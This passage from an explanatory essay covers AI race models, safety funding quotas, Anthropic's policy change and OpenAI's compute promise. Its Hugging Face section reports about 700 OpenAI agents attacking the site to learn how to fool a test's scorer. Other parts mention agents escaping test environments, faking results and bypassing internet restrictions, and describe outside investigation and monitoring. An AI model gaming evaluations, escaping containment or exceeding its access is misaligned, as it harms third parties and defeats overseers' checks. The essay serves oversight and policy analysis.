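up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 1, both choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to move.

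Both teams would do better if they agreed on full safety. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But without a way to enforce the agreement, each could gain by cutting its own safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
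| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats a large field. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. So does a higher µ, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

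When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1 allow a safety level of 0.25. The second team could catch up only by cutting its safety to zero, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has nothing to gain. When µ is 1, two teams are a third of a point apart on average. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level therefore averages a third, and the chance of disaster is 67%.

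#### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised their comparison of private and public knowledge by adding luck. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. In the later one, two states compete and a lead only improves the odds:

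chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

When states' capabilities are public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability.

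The result matters to outside groups that test models and publish the scores, since each developer can see from the scores how close its rivals are. Publishing them is probably safe if luck plays a large part in AI development, but it could intensify a race in which even a small lead decides the winner.

#### Whether developers really want to race

All these results depend on how much developers want to beat each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to treating the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. Developers who accepted this would have good selfish reasons to slow down.

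Competition can push people into unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, and participants had far less at stake than a company would.

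### How developers can use up a safety advance

Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example is easy to extend to safety research, which they didn't model. In the version used here, neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both choose a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose outside researchers publish a method that adds 0.2 to every team's safety without slowing them down. Each team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3 to go faster, so total safety stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.7, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. This happens because the method helps both teams equally, which leaves them with the same incentive to trade safety for speed. If each team knows its own capability, the teams offset only part of the gain. The chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 63%, whereas it would have fallen to 47% if they had kept their precautions unchanged.

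A larger advance does reduce the risk. If the method adds 0.6, both teams drop all their own precautions to gain speed. They then have none left to give up, so their safety level stays at 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

A method that reduces how much safety slows a team down works much better. Suppose it halves the speed lost for each unit of safety. A team that cuts corners then gains only half as much speed, which has the same effect on the race as doubling µ. The last row of the table shows the result. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero when no team knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 33% or 42% in the other two cases.

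#### The safety-performance trade-off

Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and Paolo Bova built a more general model of the same choice. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a curve that shows the highest safety a company can achieve at each level of performance. A breakthrough in safety raises the curve, so a company could become safer while keeping its present performance. It could also move along the new curve to a more powerful and riskier system, which competition encourages.

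Economists call this risk compensation. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster but will usually still be safer overall. In a race between AI developers, the extra speed can cancel the whole safety benefit, because each company also has to respond to the others speeding up.

Companies stop offsetting safety improvements by taking more risk once they reach a performance boundary, where going faster is too expensive. Any further safety improvement then reduces risk. Small improvements are therefore most useful when companies are already reckless and have little caution left to give up. Fairly careful companies are more likely to respond to a small improvement by taking more risk, and only a very large improvement is certain to help.

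*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes races in which a safety advance raises the total risk. In its model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version it understands better. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without danger, but its rival may win first.

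In one worked example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead of the other. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time someone uses it:

| Chance of disaster per use | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Neither uses its most powerful version |
| About 17% to 20% | They use it only if the state behind catches up |
| Below about 17% | Both use it at every stage |

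An advance that cuts this chance from just above 20% to just below 17% makes each use safer but raises the total risk, because it leads both states to use the technology's most dangerous version. Once both are using that version at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the risk again. When enmity is higher, states are willing to use the dangerous version sooner, so a safety advance is more likely to help.

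An increase in total risk is much less likely in practice than a partial offset. Modeling Cooperation notes that such an increase requires restrictive assumptions in the general model and is "highly unlikely to apply". Stafford and colleagues' paper is also a preliminary draft about states and weapons. They advise researchers to consider holding back small safety advances until these can reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making a less powerful version of the technology safe so that states will use it instead. This advice makes more sense for autonomous weapons than for a chatbot that companies have already released. *Information in risky technology races*, by some of the same modellers, warns against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

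### What independent research can change

The relevant variable in these models is the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a system safer. The models don't include the number of safety researchers. A method that lowers the tax costs the same to use whether safety is 1% or 10% of AI research, so for this kind of work the total amount of good research matters more than its share.

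Independent researchers can make safety measures less of a burden for every developer at once by publishing what they find. They should also test how much a method slows or weakens a model, because a technique that works well in a paper may never reach a product if it does too much of either. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they rejected fixes that weakened a model.

A low tax doesn't guarantee that developers will adopt a method. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible inside a company, but may account for less than half of the explanation. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues more pessimistically that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons,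 while cautious ones lose revenue by turning down profitable work on safety grounds. Low-tax methods reduce the cautious companies' disadvantage but can't remove it if caution also means refusing customers.

The other way to help is to provide evidence for rules that bind everyone. In the two-team example, a regulator that required a safety level of at least 0.8 would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. Neither team would fall behind the other, because both would slow down equally. But someone has to check whether a system meets the standard, and a company in a race has reasons to overstate how safe its system is. Outside researchers can develop the tests, check the company's results and tell the public when they disagree with them.

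Safety's share of research matters much more when the work is checking companies' models. Checks have to be repeated for each new model, so this resembles the earlier case in which safety work grows with AI. Evaluators also hire from the same small group of people as the companies they check. If companies' budgets grow much faster than nonprofits' budgets, nonprofits may lose the staff who know how frontier models work.

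### Safety research that speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research that also made AI more capable. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern method partly as safety work, because many human goals are easier to recognise than to write down.

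RLHF also made language models far more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the commercial race that those researchers now worry about.

One reply is that companies would have found RLHF anyway, because it was so profitable. In that case, the harm is limited to safety researchers making it available months or years earlier, and nobody can measure how much earlier. Another reply is that RLHF spread because it was useful. Its alignment tax, the performance lost by aligning a model, was close to zero or even negative, so developers needed no persuading. A safer method that made products worse would have spread more slowly.

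In the race model, published research that speeds up every team by the same amount changes neither the ranking nor the safety each team chooses. The harm in this case is lost time, as in the deadline example. If one company makes a discovery and keeps it secret, its lead grows, and it can use that lead to add safety or to make winning more certain.

Redwood's model also suggests that progress in capabilities makes a developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety, if each gain in usefulness is worth less to it than the last. This assumes a reasonable developer, and one with a rival close behind may be unable to give up any usefulness.

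The RLHF example is a good reason to ask how much each project would speed up AI, but not to oppose safety research in general. A better test for dangerous behaviour, for instance, has much less commercial value than a better way to train a chatbot.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 and gave competition as a reason. Under the old policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the danger was material. Version 3.4, in force since July, still has the appendix.

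According to the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, a company that paused alone would leave the least careful developers to decide how fast AI advanced, and careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

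This closely resembles the race model, in which a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. But the model gives only limited support to the argument against pausing unilaterally. Suppose one of the two teams in the original example moves from a safety level of 0.5 to full safety, and its rival doesn't react. The first team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. The team gives up most of its chance of winning, but the world is still slightly safer.

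If the rival sees the commitment and believes it, the rival has a comfortable lead and less reason to gamble. Its best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. The expected payoff of the team that made the promise also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. This is the best case for a binding promise, but it requires a single rival that also fears disaster, because several rivals would still race each other.

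The change may also have been smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment.

Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* described an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed signs of racing, including the new policy and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei listed costly decisions in the other direction, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports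 that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. A simple race model wouldn't predict this delay from a company with close rivals.

One company's policy can't show how much competition affects safety. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to drop the promise, and any company could easily say that its rivals would otherwise overtake it. Better evidence would be safety spending that rose and fell with developers' leads, at several developers whose leads changed at different times.

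### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest recent case of a small outside group changing what the public knew about a frontier developer. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

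The outside assessors found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Before their report, people had believed that only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The assessors also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, as was commonly believed. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

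It is harder to tell whether the three investigators made OpenAI's systems safer. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and its isolation of models during tests (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But it might have made the same changes without METR, since it had also run its own investigation and hired the security company CrowdStrike, and METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

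OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but admits that it considered how to keep companies willing to invite investigators when it made some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the report wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

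The case can't show that small groups usually have this much influence. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI faced public questions whether or not it invited outsiders to investigate. The comparison leaves out incidents that companies kept private or investigated without outsiders. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If each case took three people six days on site to investigate, the total would be about 800 person-days, or less than four years' work for one person. Even with much more analysis off site, a small organisation could do much of this work if companies gave it access.

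Continuous scrutiny needs many more people. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, and agreed to let them publish without prior approval, with limited redactions. METR had worse terms at OpenAI. But six people are about a sixth of METR's reported staff, so the same arrangement at six developers would require roughly all of them.

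Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks Anthropic should add more as its models become more capable. Otherwise, each evaluator will have more to check every year, even if METR keeps growing.

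Even with more evaluators, their work would still depend on staff being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

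Paying evaluators can also create a conflict of interest. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and which already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has significant other business with a developer should do this work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund themselves, which would avoid the conflict, but the number of evaluators would then depend on donors.

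## Case records: reserved shares for safety and slower AI development

Two direct ways to raise safety's share of AI research are to reserve part of the budget for safety and to slow down other AI research. Frontier developers have promised to reserve budget for safety and have briefly slowed other research, but neither has yet raised safety's share by a measurable amount.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

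In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team needed a lot of computing power because it hoped to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI said the effort would add to its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

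The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

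OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so some of the computing could have gone to other groups. The four years don't end until July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, which it had little reason to do if it planned to deliver most of the computing in the fourth.

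#### A fixed amount in a growing total

The words "secured to date" tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. As the company acquired more, the promised amount became a smaller share of the total.

The table assumes that OpenAI's computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, which is Stanford HAI's figure for growth in world capacity. OpenAI's capacity may have grown faster or slower.

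| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Even on the more generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while using less than 2% of its computing on superintelligence over the four years. Reserving 20% of the growing total would have taken about 13 times as much computing. On the reading that left most of the computing until last, the final allocation would have been 14–17% of the 2023 stock, or under 0.5% of the total by then.

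The fixed amount might still have been enough to find a method that researchers only need to find once, but it would not have kept up with tests that have to be repeated for every new model. A promise to spend 20% of each quarter's actual computing would have avoided this problem, and OpenAI already set its computing budgets every quarter.

### The one-third proposal

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known target for the whole field in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

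Their main reason was that safety problems won't go away as models get bigger. A company can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, but problems such as detecting a convincing falsehood need dedicated research. They also argued that more research might make quick progress on many of these problems because so few people had worked on them, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

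Bengio and colleagues support the figure of one third only by saying that safety funding should be comparable to capabilities funding. They don't derive it from an estimate of how much work the problems need. Their definition of safety covers bias, robustness and defences against misuse as well as loss of control, so spending a third of the budget on safety is a less demanding target than spending a third on catastrophic risks alone.

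The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, made the same demand of leading developers in October 2023. Its statement also called for governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. A quota for companies alone would make independent work a smaller share of safety research. If the 90 technical safety staff at frontier developers in McAleese's 2025 headcount grew 5.6-fold to about 500, matching an increase from 6% to a third, and the rest of the field stayed the same size, the independent share would fall from 65% (400 of 614 people) to 39% (400 of about 1,020). Independent work's share of all AI research would stay the same if the companies moved existing researchers to safety.

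#### How close anyone has come

No frontier developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. The closest public figure comes from Anthropic, which devoted about 6% of its computing for AI research and development to safety in one week of July 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Safety's share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

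Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. If that also held for the first half of 2026, safety's 6% share would have been roughly $320 million over those six months, and a third would have been $1.8 billion. All 13 funders on Manifund's list together expect to give about $1.8 billion in the whole of 2026.

Governments haven't set a share either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord reserves no computing for safety research. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says three states have laws on developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage risk. The federal law it proposes would set minimum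 standards for those frameworks.

The most developed proposal for a legally required share is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). As Gan describes it, developers would have to reserve minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. One reader of the post objected that no federal statute mentions how companies allocate computing, so an agency would have to rely on broad emergency or defence powers. The reader thought courts would be sceptical, since the Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use a law granting such powers to impose tariffs. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law.

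### Objections to a fixed share

#### Relabelling

A company can meet a quota by changing what it counts as safety. Anthropic could raise safety's share of its research computing from 6% to a third without any new safety research by relabelling 29% of the rest. The most obvious candidate would be work on making models more reliable or better at following instructions, because it serves both safety and the company's other research aims.

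The accounts needed to catch this also don't exist yet. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% relies on "best-effort" labels for a single week, and according to the company's stock market filing, it plans computing as one pool instead of by individual task. Even careful readers can misread what such a figure covers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the same 6–12% as going to "safety monitoring", a much narrower activity than safety research.

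#### Safetywashing

Safety tests may also mislead an auditor who ignores the labels and checks whether models are getting safer. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' safety benchmark scores with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore raise those scores by training a larger model and present the general improvement as safety progress.

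Ren and colleagues propose counting as safety research only work whose goals can be measured separately from general capability. This would make a quota harder to game, but it would exclude some useful work, since a benchmark that correlates with capability may still measure a real danger. The argument for excluding such work is that developers will probably make that progress even without a reserved budget. Some robustness research would count and some would not, because Bengio and colleagues report that some aspects of robustness improve as models grow while others stay the same or get worse.

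#### Nobody knows the right share

The share in the one-third proposal could as easily have been a fifth or a half. Gan's model of a frontier developer shows why no calculation is likely to settle the question. In its starting scenario, capability research uses 50% of the computing, customers use 45% and safety research uses 5%, or about 9% of research computing. If safety rose to a third of research computing and the increase came from customers' share, they would be left with 25% of all computing. By Gan's formulas, they would lose about a quarter of their services during the most dangerous stage of development, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75% to about 46%. A higher safety share would reduce the risk further but leave customers with fewer services, so the best share depends on how much people are willing to give up.

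The same model suggests that a regulator needn't wait for better evidence. Gan tested a fixed division of computing, chosen in advance, under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work doesn't speed up capabilities, the fixed choice raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best constant division for each set. In the other three, where it does, the increase reached almost six points. So it is more important to know whether safety research also makes AI more capable (the relabelling problem again) than how productive it is.

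#### Audits and disclosure

The best reply to all three objections is to publish the figures and let outsiders check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power, and says independent evaluators inside the company will monitor such numbers. Anthropic accepts that developers have no standard method yet. Published research can't replace these figures because companies keep most of their capabilities work secret.

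Disclosure is also useful without a quota. If several developers reported safety's share every quarter under the same audited definition, outsiders could see whether it was rising or falling, and a company that changed its labels would have to explain any resulting jump. An auditor would still have to judge borderline projects, but could count them separately so readers could include or exclude them.

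### Calls to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company.

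The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). It didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the reason to act early is that a slowdown requires cooperation between companies and governments, which they can't arrange at short notice.

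Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked developers to admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of their work, and governments to regulate AI and cooperate internationally. According to Gan's summary, Amodei argued for spending the extra time on safety research.

The objections were mostly about who should control the pace. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. Altman and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang thought companies could pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted developers to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman had already accepted the need for more time, telling a podcast in July that society might have to "harden" against new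 AI capabilities. Leaving the pace to companies creates the dilemma in that headline, because each one risks losing ground if it slows down alone.

#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its September post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which started on 28 August. Later in September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

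Anthropic disclosed in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability. Since October it has also postponed the start of training for its next model.

These pauses were responses to particular failures of security or control, and none set a common pace for the industry. They may also have delayed some safety research, because OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations and Anthropic's covered outside tests, and researchers use both to find dangerous behaviour. A pause intended to give safety researchers more time would have to let them keep working on the models.

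The US government has begun to delay AI in a different way. ARI says the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models, using unspecified criteria. Blocking a release protects the public from that model but doesn't stop the company from training a stronger one. It could even speed up research if the company gives its researchers the computing power customers would have used.

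### More time or a larger budget

Slower growth in the AI industry and faster growth in the safety field can lead to the same safety share but very different amounts of safety work. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 1,100 safety researchers have until AI research reaches ten times its present size to do their work.

| Yearly growth | Time available | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
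| Safety 21%, AI 35% | 7.7 years | 17,400 researcher-years |
| Safety raised to 35%, AI 35% | 7.7 years | 28,300 researcher-years |
| Safety 21%, AI slowed to 21% | 12.1 years | 47,100 researcher-years |

Both changes stop safety's share from falling and leave the safety field ten times its present size. Slowing AI produces two-thirds more safety work because researchers have over four extra years. The extra time also helps with problems that money can't solve quickly, such as training senior researchers or finishing experiments that must run in sequence. However, donors would have to fund those extra years, and the slowdown would have to cover every developer that could otherwise reach the deadline first.

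The pauses so far were far too short to have this effect. In two weeks, 1,100 people do about 42 researcher-years of work. If AI research had been growing 35% a year and the whole industry had stopped for those two weeks, safety's share would have been about 1% higher, for example 1.01% instead of 1%. A pause may still be well worth having for the repairs it lets a company make to its safeguards.

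A developer can also reserve computing for safety and slow AI development at the same time by moving computing from capability research to safety research. Gan compares this with taking the computing from customers. In the main version of Gan's model, once research uses more than about 64% of all computing, slowing capability research harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. Below that level, which option harms customers less depends on whether they could use the chips that research no longer needs when development ends.

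According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. The 73% includes serving free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the share spent on research could still be below 64%. Gan concludes that Anthropic should pay for extra safety work by slowing its capability research.
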